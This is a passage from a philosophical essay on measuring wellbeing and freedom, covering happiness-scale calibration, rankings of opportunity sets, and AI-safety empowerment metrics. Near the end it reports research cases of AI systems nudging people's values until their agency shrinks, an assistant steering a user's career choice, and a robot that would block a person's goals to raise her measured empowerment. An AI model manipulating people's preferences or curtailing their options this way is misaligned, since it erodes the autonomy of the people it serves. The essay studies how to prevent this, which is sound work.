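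Regnault's test could also have failed, either because several types of thermometer each agreed among themselves but disagreed with the other types, or because no type passed. Physicists also couldn't check their answer by putting it back into an equation, as one can with Newton's method. Because they had no true temperatures to compare against, Chang judges progress by other merits, such as consistency and scope.

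Physicists had stronger grounds for ordering temperatures than for saying how much they differed. Skow argues in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* that the only strong reason to believe in facts about how much hotter one thing is than another comes from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of very large numbers of particles. Thermodynamics, the older theory of heat, gave only weak reasons. A science can apparently make a lot of progress with a good ordering and a provisional scale.

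### Theory first, measure first, or both together

Hersch wants the science of wellbeing to follow Chang's example. He calls this approach coherentism and contrasts it with two others that he finds in current research.

Foundationalism holds that we should work out what wellbeing is and then design a measure to fit. Hersch objects that philosophers have disagreed about wellbeing since antiquity, so a researcher who looks to them for a foundation finds many competing theories. His deeper objection is that, even if philosophers agreed, foundationalism would not let anything researchers learn by measuring wellbeing change the theory. If thermometer makers had waited for the correct theory of heat, they would have waited until the nineteenth century, and physicists would have had much less evidence with which to find it.

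Some philosophers try to avoid the dispute over theories of wellbeing. Daniel Hausman, for instance, argues that satisfied preferences can be evidence of wellbeing whichever theory is true. Hersch thinks this is still foundationalism, because Hausman looks for a justification that is settled before measurement begins.

Operationalism is Bridgman's view that the measuring procedure defines the concept. Few wellbeing researchers would go that far, and Hersch admits that the label may be too strong, but he thinks their practice comes close. Economists can refine their measures of national income, and psychologists their life-satisfaction surveys, without saying how either relates to wellbeing. Hersch objects that we then learn nothing about how to measure wellbeing itself. The restriction is also easy to forget. In one of his examples, a 2014 policy report, O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge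 disagreement about what overall wellbeing is and limit themselves to people's reports of happiness and satisfaction, but then say they will often call this "wellbeing" for short.

Under coherentism, researchers start with a rough theory and a rough measure and revise each in light of the other. Hersch illustrates this with Alexandrova's view that "wellbeing" means different things in different contexts, such as a doctor's visit or a policy for poor families. If so, a ministry may need separate measures for children and for the chronically ill. But a government that divides money between the two groups has to compare them, so Hersch infers that we still need a general but coarse measure for comparing whole contexts. This suggestion is sensible, but it isn't yet much like Regnault's work, because no instrument reading prompted the revision.

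#### Objections to coherentism

The philosopher Nicole Hassoun thinks researchers should start from a well-justified theory. Otherwise, she warns, they may use a measure for the wrong purpose, choose poor proxies, or fail to measure anything interesting. She criticises a World Bank poverty measure for describing a population's average when the aim is to know how individuals are doing. Hersch replies that we can see this fault without a theory of poverty, since an average is obviously a poor guide to how poverty is distributed.

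Hersch is right about that case, but finding a fault in a measure is easier than repairing it. Hassoun also criticises the Human Poverty Index 1, which combines three indicators without justifying the choice of indicators or their weights. Hersch says that moving back and forth between measure and theory would reveal this, and that researchers could then change the index or drop it. To change it well, though, someone has to decide how much one kind of deprivation matters compared with another, and coherence alone may not favour any answer.

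Roberto Fumagalli's work on wellbeing measures points to a different difficulty. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) cites it as evidence that different instruments often give diverging scores, even when researchers mean them to measure the same phenomenon. The paper also mentions that people's reports of how they feel in the moment can differ from their later reports of the same period. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because air thermometers passed his test. If wellbeing measures keep diverging, coherentists will have to explain which ones to reject and why.

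### What construct validation tests

Psychologists use a procedure called construct validation, which resembles Regnault's. They check whether scores on a questionnaire correlate with the things they should and are unrelated to the things they shouldn't be. One common questionnaire is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". High scorers should be more optimistic than average and have higher self-esteem. Scores that depended heavily on some trivial event just before the survey would count against the scale.

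Some early experiments suggested that minor events affect how people answer wellbeing questionnaires. In one, people who had just found a dime rated their lives more highly. Lange and Grünbaum note that some later replications found most effects of this kind to be small or absent. This is encouraging for the questionnaires, but it mainly shows that their scores are stable.

Agreement between independent questionnaires is some evidence of validity. But deciding which correlations to look for takes a theory. If scores rise on sunny days, one researcher may call the rise a measurement error, and another may conclude that sunshine makes people happier.

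Alexandrova and the philosopher Daniel Haybron argue that psychologists neglect this part of the work and that construct validation relies on "plausible-seeming correlations with relevant-seeming variables" (quoted in Ingelström and van der Deijl, *Can happiness measures be calibrated?*, 2021). Elsewhere Alexandrova says the practice shows "willful ignorance" of available theory. Ingelström and van der Deijl give the example of a happiness questionnaire whose scores correlate with optimism. Optimists may be happier, or they may be equally happy but rate themselves higher. Either could be true, so a researcher who has no theory of how optimism works can't use the correlation to validate the questionnaire.

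Despite these criticisms, Alexandrova thinks that construct validation, done properly, can answer doubts about whether questionnaires measure wellbeing. Lange and Grünbaum say that depends on the reason for the doubt. Some theories describe how signs of wellbeing, such as good moods and health, relate to one another, while others are about what wellbeing is. Correlations bear directly on the first kind, but they bear on the second only if we allow scientific findings to change our view of what wellbeing is, and many moral philosophers don't. Someone who thinks that a man with a happy but deluded life is badly off, however pleasant it feels to him, won't change her mind because two questionnaires about how he feels are strongly correlated, and it isn't clear that she should.

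### Calibrating a happiness scale

Even if we set that dispute aside and try to measure only happiness, understood as a state of mind, we still have to calibrate the scale. This means establishing how its readings relate to happiness and how uncertain that relation is. Ingelström and van der Deijl argue that this is unusually hard because the person who answers the question is part of the instrument. Her answer depends on both how happy she is and her standards for giving a 7 or an 8. Researchers can observe neither, so they can't work out how happy she is from her answer alone.

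#### Two people who both answer 7

Suppose happiness has a true level from 0 to 100, which nobody can observe. Ruth and Tom both rate their happiness from 0 to 10. Ruth has had a hard life, and she uses 0 for a true level of 20 and 10 for a true level of 80. Tom has had an easier life, and he uses 0 for a true level of 40 and 10 for a true level of 100. For both of them, one point on the rating scale equals 6 units of true happiness.

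Someone's true level of happiness is *a* + *br*, where *r* is the answer they give, *a* is the level they call 0, and *b* is how much each point adds. Suppose Ruth and Tom both answer 7 and each point adds 6 for both of them, but Ruth's 0 is at level 20 and Tom's is at 40. Ruth's level is then 20 + 42 = 62 and Tom's is 40 + 42 = 82. A researcher who took their answers at face value would call them equally happy.

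If both answers then rise to 8, each person has gained 6 units, so the researcher would be right to say they gained equally. We need only *b* to be the same for both people to compare gains, but we need *a* to be the same as well to compare levels. Plant (2020) distinguishes these two kinds of comparability in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*. If Tom instead used 10 for a level of 70, each point on his scale would represent 3 units, and equal gains on the scale would correspond to unequal gains in happiness.

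A person's standards can also change over time. Plant gives the example of Sam, who reports 8, has an accident, and reports 8 again two years later. He may have recovered his happiness, or he may have become less happy and lowered his idea of what a 10 would be.

#### Plant's defence

Plant (2024) thinks these worries are real but argues in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* that people's scales are probably similar enough for most purposes. He argues that people who answer a survey want researchers to understand them, so each person tries to use the scale as others would. He compares this to meeting a stranger in New York without having agreed on a place. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where they would go, the most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. On a happiness scale, Plant thinks the obvious choice is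 to make all the steps equal and to let 0 and 10 stand for the realistic extremes of human happiness. Random differences between people would then cancel out in a large sample, but a difference shared by a whole group, such as a nation, would not.

Besides arguing about what it would be sensible for people to do, Plant reviews evidence about what they actually do, starting with whether their steps are equal. In a study by Andrew Oswald, people marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the marks rose almost linearly with measured height. This suggests that people's steps are equal, at least for something they can see, but it doesn't show that they share endpoints. Plant points out that a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall", because Dutch men are on average about three and a half inches taller than Albanian men. Ruth and Tom have this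 problem even though both use equal steps. Plant replies that happiness varies less between societies than height does, because people everywhere know of extremes such as falling in love and bereavement.

For changes over time, Plant cites Caspar Kaiser's analysis of a survey that asked people how their lives were going now, how they had been going a year earlier, and whether they had improved. About 6,000 of roughly 75,000 people contradicted themselves, for instance by reporting an improvement while giving a lower number than the year before. Kaiser treated every contradiction as a change in how the person used the scale. Even on that assumption, the main findings kept their direction, including the link between unemployment and lower wellbeing.

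To compare people, researchers ask them all to rate the same imaginary life. One example is John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, little spare money and grandchildren who visit regularly. If Danes rate John's life more highly than Germans do, researchers can infer that Danes give higher numbers in general and adjust for it. Angelini and colleagues did this for several European countries. Denmark fell from first place to third, but Plant estimates that the average country moved by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a worldwide comparison by Montgomery, women scored 2.95 and men 2.93, but adjustment lowered the women's score to 2.91, below the men's.

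This method assumes that everyone thinks John is doing equally well. About 30% of Germans rated him as satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and about 20% as dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some may use the scale differently, but others may disagree about how a widower with attentive grandchildren is likely to feel.

Plant makes a good case that large differences between groups are real. It is hard to believe that Finland's average life satisfaction of 7.8 and Afghanistan's of 2.4 differ only because people in the two countries use the scale differently. Different scale use could explain a gap of 0.02 between men and women, however, and Plant accepts that small distortions remain possible. In *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, his summary of the 2020 paper, he calls the evidence "thin-ish".

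A company that wanted to know whether its assistant made users happier could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its users. People like Ruth would then be about as common in one half as in the other, and so would people like Tom. But the experiment would mislead the company if the assistant changed people's standards, which it might do by talking with them about their lives.

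### Does wellbeing have a starting order?

Thermometry began with judgements of hotter and colder that people already shared. People also agree about who is better or worse off, at least at the extremes. Nearly everyone thinks that a destitute and grieving person is worse off than the same person would be with a home, friends and work she enjoys. Plant relies on this kind of judgement when he says that the international rankings look credible because safe, rich countries come out on top. This is a legitimate check, just as it was legitimate to trust a thermoscope because it rose in hot soup.

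People's rankings of wellbeing stop agreeing sooner than their rankings of temperature, though. When lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, people accept that it has one temperature and look for a mistake. But two people may disagree about how well John's life is going even when both are exactly right about his feelings. One may think that his contentment is what matters, and the other that he has lost most of what he wanted from life. An instrument that measured his contentment perfectly would not settle their disagreement.

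Ingelström and van der Deijl add that physicists discovered stable relations between temperature and other quantities, which let researchers check thermometers against something other than other thermometers. The social sciences have few relations as stable. Ingelström and van der Deijl think the most promising way to calibrate happiness scales is to link happiness to behaviour or brain activity, but this work has hardly begun. If it succeeded, we would know more about how happy people are, but we would still have to ask how much happiness contributes to a good life.

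Convergence between measures can't settle a dispute about what is good, but measurement can still affect the dispute. Suppose someone believes that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, and then learns that people's satisfaction swings from day to day with whatever they happen to be thinking about. She could keep her theory and accept that their wellbeing swings too, but she might reasonably decide that satisfaction was never quite what she meant by wellbeing. Such evidence makes a theory more or less attractive without proving it true or false, and coherentism seems most useful for wellbeing when it works this way.

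Alexandrova calls statements such as "unemployment lowers wellbeing" mixed claims, because they are empirical claims with at least one term whose definition depends on a value judgement. "Unemployed people report lower life satisfaction" is purely empirical, and researchers can test it with a survey. To draw a conclusion about wellbeing from it, they have to judge that life satisfaction is at least part of what makes a life go well. Alexandrova wants researchers to keep making mixed claims, since people care about wellbeing and not about survey answers for their own sake. But she wants them to state the value judgement openly and check whether their conclusion would hold under a different one.

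The claim that unemployment lowers wellbeing would probably hold under different definitions of wellbeing, because losing a job tends to leave people with less money and less satisfaction, and most of them didn't want to lose it. The claim that long evenings with a chatbot improve wellbeing is less secure. If a user enjoys those evenings but never retrains as a teacher, as they wanted to, the claim depends on whether wellbeing is pleasure or getting what one wants. Making the questionnaire more accurate wouldn't settle which of these the company should count, so somebody would have to decide, perhaps together with the users.

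## Measuring freedom by counting options

Freedom seems easier to measure than wellbeing because we can apparently count someone's options without judging which are good. Suppose a town has a train, a red hire car and a blue hire car. A resident who can use all three has more options than one who can only take the train, and people can agree on this even if some hate cars. The options open to a person make up her opportunity set. If we could rank opportunity sets by how much freedom they offer without judging the options in them, we could measure one value, freedom, without making any value judgments.

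### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

The clearest attempt to do this comes from two economists, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They started from three axioms, which are conditions that a ranking of opportunity sets should meet:

1. All one-option sets offer equal freedom. Someone who can only take the train is as free as someone who can only take the blue car, since neither has a choice.
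2. Having a choice beats having none. The train and the red car together offer more freedom than the train alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets preserves their ranking, and so does removing an option that they share. This axiom is called independence.

They also assumed that the ranking is consistent, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that only one ranking meets all these conditions, in which sets with more options offer more freedom and sets with the same number of options tie.

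A short proof, close to one by Foster (2010) in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, has two steps. The first shows that sets of the same size tie. Swapping one option in a set, *a*, for an option outside it, *b*, makes no difference to freedom. The sets {*a*} and {*b*} tie because each has one option, and by independence they still tie after we add the rest of the original set to both, one option at a time. Enough of these swaps will turn any set into any other set of the same size.

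The other step is to show that larger sets offer more freedom. The set {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*} because it gives a choice. Adding the same further options to both sets preserves this ranking, so one extra option always increases freedom. If A has more options than B, we can remove options from A until the two are the same size. The reduced set offers as much freedom as B but less than A, so A offers more freedom than B.

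In the town, the three one-option sets therefore tie at the bottom, the three pairs tie in the middle, and the full set comes top. By this measure, someone with a train and a red car is exactly as free as someone with a red car and a blue car, because the train alone ties with the blue car alone, and adding the red car to both preserves the tie. But a second colour of car seems to add much less freedom than a train does.

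Pattanaik and Xu raised this example themselves and called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can meet every condition on an attractive list. Here one ranking does meet them all, but they thought it so crude that at least one axiom had to be rejected. They suggested rejecting independence, because how much freedom an option adds to a set should depend on how different it is from the options already there.

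Foster instead identifies the first axiom as the problem. He weakens the second axiom, so that an extra option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, and he drops the half of independence that concerns removing options. The only rankings that remain are counting and counting up to a ceiling, beyond which extra options add nothing. (With a ceiling of one, all sets tie.) Under all of these rankings, the train and red car still tie with the two cars. So weakening the other axioms this way doesn't help much as long as all one-option sets are equal. That equality is hard to defend once we know anything about what people want, since it makes a person whose only option is a job she loves exactly as free as a person whose only option is a job she hates.

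### Bringing in preferences

The simplest repair is to rank each set of options by how much the person choosing values the best one. Economists call this the indirect utility ranking. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. On this ranking, Jill is as free in a society where civil engineering is her only option as in one where every career is open to her. The ranking may be a reasonable way to judge how well her career will go, but it is a strange measure of freedom.

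One could also combine the number of options with the quality of the best one, which Foster scores by how many options it beats or equals. But if we average the two, adding the same option to both sets can reverse their ranking. In Foster's example, set A has three options and a quality of 7, so it averages 5. Set B has four options and a quality of 5, so it averages 4.5. Adding an option of quality 8 to both raises A to 6 and B to 6.5. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only when number and quality agree, but with five options it leaves about 10% of comparisons undecided.

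#### Effective freedom

Under Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, an option can add freedom even if it is never chosen. Suppose Jill doesn't yet know what she will want when she chooses a career. One set of options offers her at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference she might have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. If she might prefer either teaching or engineering, having both careers open gives her more effective freedom than having only one, even though she will pick only one. If she could never prefer teaching to engineering, adding teaching to a set that already includes engineering adds no effective freedom.

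This ranking leaves many pairs of sets unranked, so Foster also describes a way to score every set by the number of options it covers. A set covers an option if, whichever preference the person turns out to have, the set contains something at least as good. The table applies this to a commuter in the town, under three assumptions about what she might want. In the first two columns, she doesn't care about a car's colour.

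| Options open to her | Always prefers the train | Might prefer the train or a car | Might have any preference at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One car | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both cars | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Train and one car | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When we are sure that she prefers the train, every set containing it gets the top score, which is the best-option ranking. When she might want any option, a set covers only the options it contains, so its score is the number of options in it. The middle column ranks a train and a car ahead of two cars, as Pattanaik and Xu wanted, but only because we left out the possibility that she cares about colour.

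Measuring freedom by counting options assumes that a person might have any preference. It gives the same weight to someone who would rather crawl to work than sit in a blue car as to someone who finds trains restful.

The economist Kenneth Arrow went further, giving each possible preference a probability and each option a numerical value under each preference. Foster illustrates this with Kamala, who likes dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others. One film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, while another is worth −3 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. If both kinds of night are equally likely, each film alone has an average value of 0. With both available, she gets 5 on dance nights and 3 on fight nights, an average of 4. Adding a third film worth 0 every night wouldn't raise this average, because she would never choose it. Arrow's method can rank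 any two sets of options, but someone has to supply the probabilities and decide how much a good dance film is worth compared with a good fight film.

All these methods require someone to decide which preferences to admit. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists several proposals from the literature, including the person's actual preferences, those she might have, those of a reasonable person, and the objectively correct values. The choice can matter a great deal. If a government decides that no reasonable person would want to be a monk, it can close every monastery without lowering anyone's measured freedom. If it admits every conceivable preference, it is back to counting cars by colour. (Whether a preference is really the person's own is a further question, and one that matters more for autonomy.)

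### Is freedom valuable whatever it is freedom to do?

Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without reference to preferences. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021), he distinguishes two ways in which freedom can be valuable. The freedom to practise medicine has specific value, which comes from the value of practising medicine. But Carter thinks freedom also has non-specific value, so that having more of it is good regardless of what it is freedom to do. If so, we need to know how much freedom people have, and we can't find out by adding up how good their options are.

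Garnett collects several reasons from the liberal tradition why freedom might have this kind of value. One is that our judgements about which options are worthwhile may be wrong, so we should keep some that we see no use for. For example, a legislator in 1900 who set out to protect only the important freedoms would probably not have thought of the freedom to marry someone of the same sex. Another reason is that everyone can learn from people who try unusual ways of living.

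Carter looks at which actions a person could perform together, rather than simply counting actions one by one. Suppose a book and a theatre ticket cost £10 each, and one person has £10 while another has £20. Either person could buy the book or the ticket, so a list of single purchases is the same for both. But only the richer person could buy both items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* applies the same idea to people who can get what they want only by bowing and scraping to a master. Such a person may be able to eat and able to refuse to bow, but not to do both. To compare quantities of action, Carter uses a physical measure, based on how much a person could change the world around her.

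#### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor criticized purely quantitative views of freedom in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), twenty years before Carter's book on measurement. A traffic light stops people from doing something they want to do, but hardly anyone considers it a serious loss of freedom, whereas a ban on worship is one. At the time, Albania's communist government had outlawed religion but the country had few traffic lights, while London had religious freedom and many traffic lights. If we count the acts that each place prevented, Albania might come out freer. Taylor thought this was absurd, because we care about restrictions according to the significance of what they restrict.

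Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Blogging at Libertarianism.Org, Part 3* (2013) uses the London and Albania comparison to argue more broadly that no non-arbitrary measure could show which society has more freedom in purely quantitative terms. On that view, the aim of maximising liberty makes no sense.

A defender of quantitative measurement could dispute this count. A red light delays a driver for a minute, after which she can go where she likes. A ban on worship stops people from attending services, building churches and teaching their children to pray, and it rules out every plan that includes any of these. If we count combinations of actions over a lifetime, Albania may have had much less freedom. But this reply still makes the comparison depend on how many options are removed. With enough traffic lights, London would count as less free, and Taylor would still say that the worshippers in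 London were better off in the way that matters.

Carter can accept this. He says that measures based on the value of options are useful but measure something other than the extent of freedom. Garnett makes a similar point with bags of apples. You may have better apples than I do without having more apples, and someone else may have a greater variety than either of us. In the same way, people in London could have less freedom than people in Albania, but far more valuable freedom.

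This seems right as a point about the word "more", but it gives up much of what people wanted from the measure. Someone deciding whether to ban worship or install a traffic light needs to know how bad each would be, which depends largely on significance. Carter's best reason for keeping a separate quantity is that our judgements of significance are fallible. That justifies giving the quantity some weight but doesn't determine how much.

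Matthew Kramer proposes a hybrid measure, which takes the physical extent of the actions open to a person and multiplies it according to the value of those actions. Carter objects that this mixes specific and non-specific value. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, defends the hybrid by arguing that measures of more ordinary things also involve evaluation. For example, we measure food in calories rather than by how filling it is, probably because people in rich countries worry more about obesity than about hunger. The example shows that values can guide the choice of what to measure, but it gives less support to putting values inside the measure, because calories can be measured without deciding whether obesity is bad.

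### What counts as one option?

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem applies to a list of options that somebody has already drawn up. Suppose one town has a train and cars in red, blue and green, while another has a train, a car and a bicycle. If cars of different colours count as different options, the first town has four options and the second has three. If all cars count as one option, the first town has two and the second still has three. The axioms don't determine which list to use. The problem of individuation is how to decide whether two possibilities count as two options or one.

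Treating the red and blue cars as one option would also remove the original puzzle, since the pair would then be a one-option set. But we would do this because colour rarely matters to people who need to get to work. Colour might matter more than the engine to someone choosing a car for a wedding.

Foster's way of scoring effective freedom has the same difficulty. In the middle column of the table, one car scores 2 and the train scores 1, even though the commuter is as likely to want one as the other. The car scores more only because the list has two colours of car, both of which one car covers. If the hire firm bought a green car, a person with just the red one would score 3. The underlying ranking avoids this by refusing to compare the car with the train, but we lose that protection when we turn it into a number. (Metrics of human power for AI systems raise a similar question about which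 outcomes to treat as distinct.)

Robert Sugden, whose argument Garnett discusses, thinks the problem can't be solved. Any measure of opportunity has to divide up the possibilities, and unless the division is arbitrary, it will reflect assumptions about what people normally or reasonably want, and so be biased against people who want something original. Sugden makes the same complaint about Carter's physical measure. A physicist may see a large change when a heavy object moves across a room, but a biologist or an artist would count different changes as large, and Sugden sees no neutral reason to prefer the physicist's view.

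Carter replies by distinguishing three ideas that people often confuse. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't favour one ethical position over others. It is value-independent if we can justify defining it that way without appealing to ethics. He thinks a measure of freedom should be value-free but need not be value-independent, because we may have ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure. Garnett broadly agrees. Our reasons for valuing opportunity can help us decide how to understand it, so the argument is about which measure is best, not whether one is possible.

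That answers Sugden's claim that measurement is impossible. It still requires someone to make a value judgement before the counting starts, and another person who valued opportunity for other reasons might choose a different measure.

#### Trying to count differences

Measuring how different the options are might avoid the dispute over whether two cars are one option or two. Pattanaik and Xu later tried sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this treats all differences between groups as equal, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much freedom of choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

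Van Hees therefore assumes that we know the distance between any two options and revises independence to take account of it. If two sets offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the set further from the new option should then offer more. If one set already offers more freedom and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, that set should still offer more after the addition. A natural measure of the distance from a set to an option is the distance from the option to the set's nearest member.

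The result is a contradiction, as an example with holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks shows. The sets {1} and {4} tie because each contains a single option. If the three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because three weeks is two weeks away from 1 but only one week from 4. If the two-week holiday is then added, it is one week from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite ranking.

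But suppose we start again from {1} and {4} and add the two-week holiday first. It is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}. Adding the three-week holiday, which is one week from the nearest member of each set, preserves this ranking, so {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 3}. Which set ranks higher therefore depends on the order in which we add the holidays.

Van Hees gets similar results with other ways of measuring the distance from a set to an option. He points to other theories that avoid the contradictions, and doesn't conclude that diversity is impossible to measure. But even a theory that worked perfectly would need distances to start with. We can measure the distance between holidays in weeks, but we have nothing as convenient for careers. Garnett reports that Lawrence Crocker thought a person free to be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than one free to be a pitcher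 or a shortstop, another baseball position. We agree because we classify jobs by what people do in them. If we classified them by their first letters, the pitcher and the poet would be the similar pair.

### Garnett's case for keeping a count

Diversity of options matters for much the same reasons that led liberals to give freedom non-specific value. Garnett points out that if someone is sure the blue car is best but turns out to be wrong, a train is better insurance than a red car. He also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers the licence in many fonts and layouts, so that its citizens have many marriage options that hardly differ.

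Carter hoped that his physical measure would roughly capture diversity. A second brand of washing powder adds little to what a person can do, because she could already wash her clothes with the first. Garnett replies with two wine lists, one offering fifty different kinds of wine and the other fifty merlots. The first list is clearly more diverse, but a physical measure would hardly distinguish the two, because drinking any of these wines has much the same physical effects.

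Garnett wants an overall assessment of a person's freedom to include the value of particular options, their variety, and their number. Garnett doesn't let variety replace number, because judgements of variety depend on human interests. Somebody with unusual interests may divide up the world differently, and a measure based only on variety would give no weight to options that matter to them but look identical to everyone else. Judgements of variety are still usually less contentious than judgements of value. Two people can agree that using a contraceptive and having an abortion differ more than using contraceptives from two packets, and still disagree completely about which set of options is more valuable.

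Counting has a more modest and more plausible role here than in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Giving a small weight to quantity offers some protection to people whose interests nobody anticipated, but it also slightly rewards the state for adding trivial options, such as marriage licences in another hundred fonts. Garnett says the size of the weight depends on how strong our reasons for neutrality are, which philosophers will have to settle by argument. He doesn't give a formula for combining the three parts.

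### Where the value judgements come back

Counting fully settles how to weight options by giving each a weight of one, but equal weights are as much a choice as any others. That choice enters through the first axiom, on which Foster puts most of the blame. Taylor's example suggests that few people would accept equal weights for crossing a road without stopping and practising their religion.

Validation is easy once there is an agreed list, since a second person can recount it. Specification is harder, because someone has to decide what belongs on the list. That includes deciding how to individuate options and when an option is open at all. Carter complains that economists who rank opportunity sets mostly start with a menu and don't ask what it takes to open or close an option. If the train fare rises from £5 to £500, a commuter with £600 can still take the train. It is hard to say whether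 the train should stay on her list without some view of what counts as a reasonable price. As for stability, the extra fonts show how someone could raise a count without giving anybody a freedom worth having.

Counting therefore can't escape the regress objection in the strong sense, which would require a measure free of value judgements. It does better in the weak sense, because the list of options is explicit. A critic can argue that the two cars should count as one option, and anyone can redo the count. A metric that had learned the same judgement from its labels would be much harder to challenge.

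A good list would still cover only part of what the company with the AI assistant wants to protect. Foster separates the options a person has from the process by which she chooses among them. His graduate, Jill, might have every career open to her but come under heavy pressure to share the preferences of a local chieftain. The nurse deciding whether to leave her ward is in a similar position if the assistant pushes her towards the teaching job. She can take either job both before and after the conversation, so the count stays at two.

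## Metrics of human power that ignore what people want

Some AI safety researchers want to build a measure of people's options into an AI system's objective. The system would act to keep people able to reach many different goals, without trying to work out which goals they have. For example, it would try to make sure that a nurse could teach, stay on her ward, or do something else, and it wouldn't need to know which she wanted.

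One reason to ignore people's goals is that an AI system can change them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which people choose among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value they place on each action drifts at random, and an AI system that represents their values perfectly also nudges it, with about 1/200 of the force of the random drift. People end up choosing one action nearly every time. The paper proposes that AI systems assess their effect on human agency separately from how well they satisfy people's current values. One commenter objected that people typically value agency, so a system that learned human values would learn this one too. If so, making agency the objective is itself a value judgement, though one that many people share.

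### Empowerment as information

The best-known measure of this kind comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the actions are the message sent, and the sensor readings are the message received. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can bring about. Someone who can walk to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in a cell has none.

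When the effects of actions are uncertain, an agent's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between its actions *A* and later states *S*, taken over all probability distributions of actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The agent does not have to follow the distribution that maximizes it, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that even an agent that seeks empowerment would behave differently.

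This definition mentions no goals, but someone still has to decide which states to distinguish. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the result also depends on how far ahead we look and how finely we distinguish states. A person who can turn a dial to any of 1,000 positions has about 10 bits of empowerment if every position counts, but 1 bit if only "on" and "off" count.

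*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that maximised a person's empowerment would block every goal she might have. She might have any of four goals and has three steps in which to act. The robot can either let her reach the goals or block them and give her a board of seven switches unrelated to them. With the board, she can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, so she has eight choices at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals open, she can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits.

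Empowerment also stays the same if somebody secretly swaps the buttons on a control panel, because each button still has a distinct effect. But the person using the panel would now get the wrong result every time.

The measure also covers only one person at a time. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued its own goals. The bystander had less empowerment than it did with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the setup.

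### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also ignore people's actual goals, but their measure includes possible goals. Their AI system, which they call a robot, has a model of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the nurse is a teacher. The robot also has a model of how a person would act for each goal she might have.

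The first quantity is goal-attainment capability, *C*. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has reached an end state without it. Otherwise it equals the average *C* of the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* slightly below 1. *C* is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. If the nurse has an even chance of becoming a teacher in three steps, and *γ* is 0.99, *C* is 0.5 × 0.99³, or about 0.485.

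The second quantity is the person's individual power, *I*, which adds up her capabilities over all the goals on the list:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + *C*₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal that a person can reach half the time counts for less than half as much as one she can always reach.

#### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms as far as they can. Their six axioms for *C* require, for example, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. The axioms still allow many formulas that transform the capabilities, average them, and then transform the result. Heitzig and Potham say a pragmatic choice is more honest here, and they pick the simplest formula.

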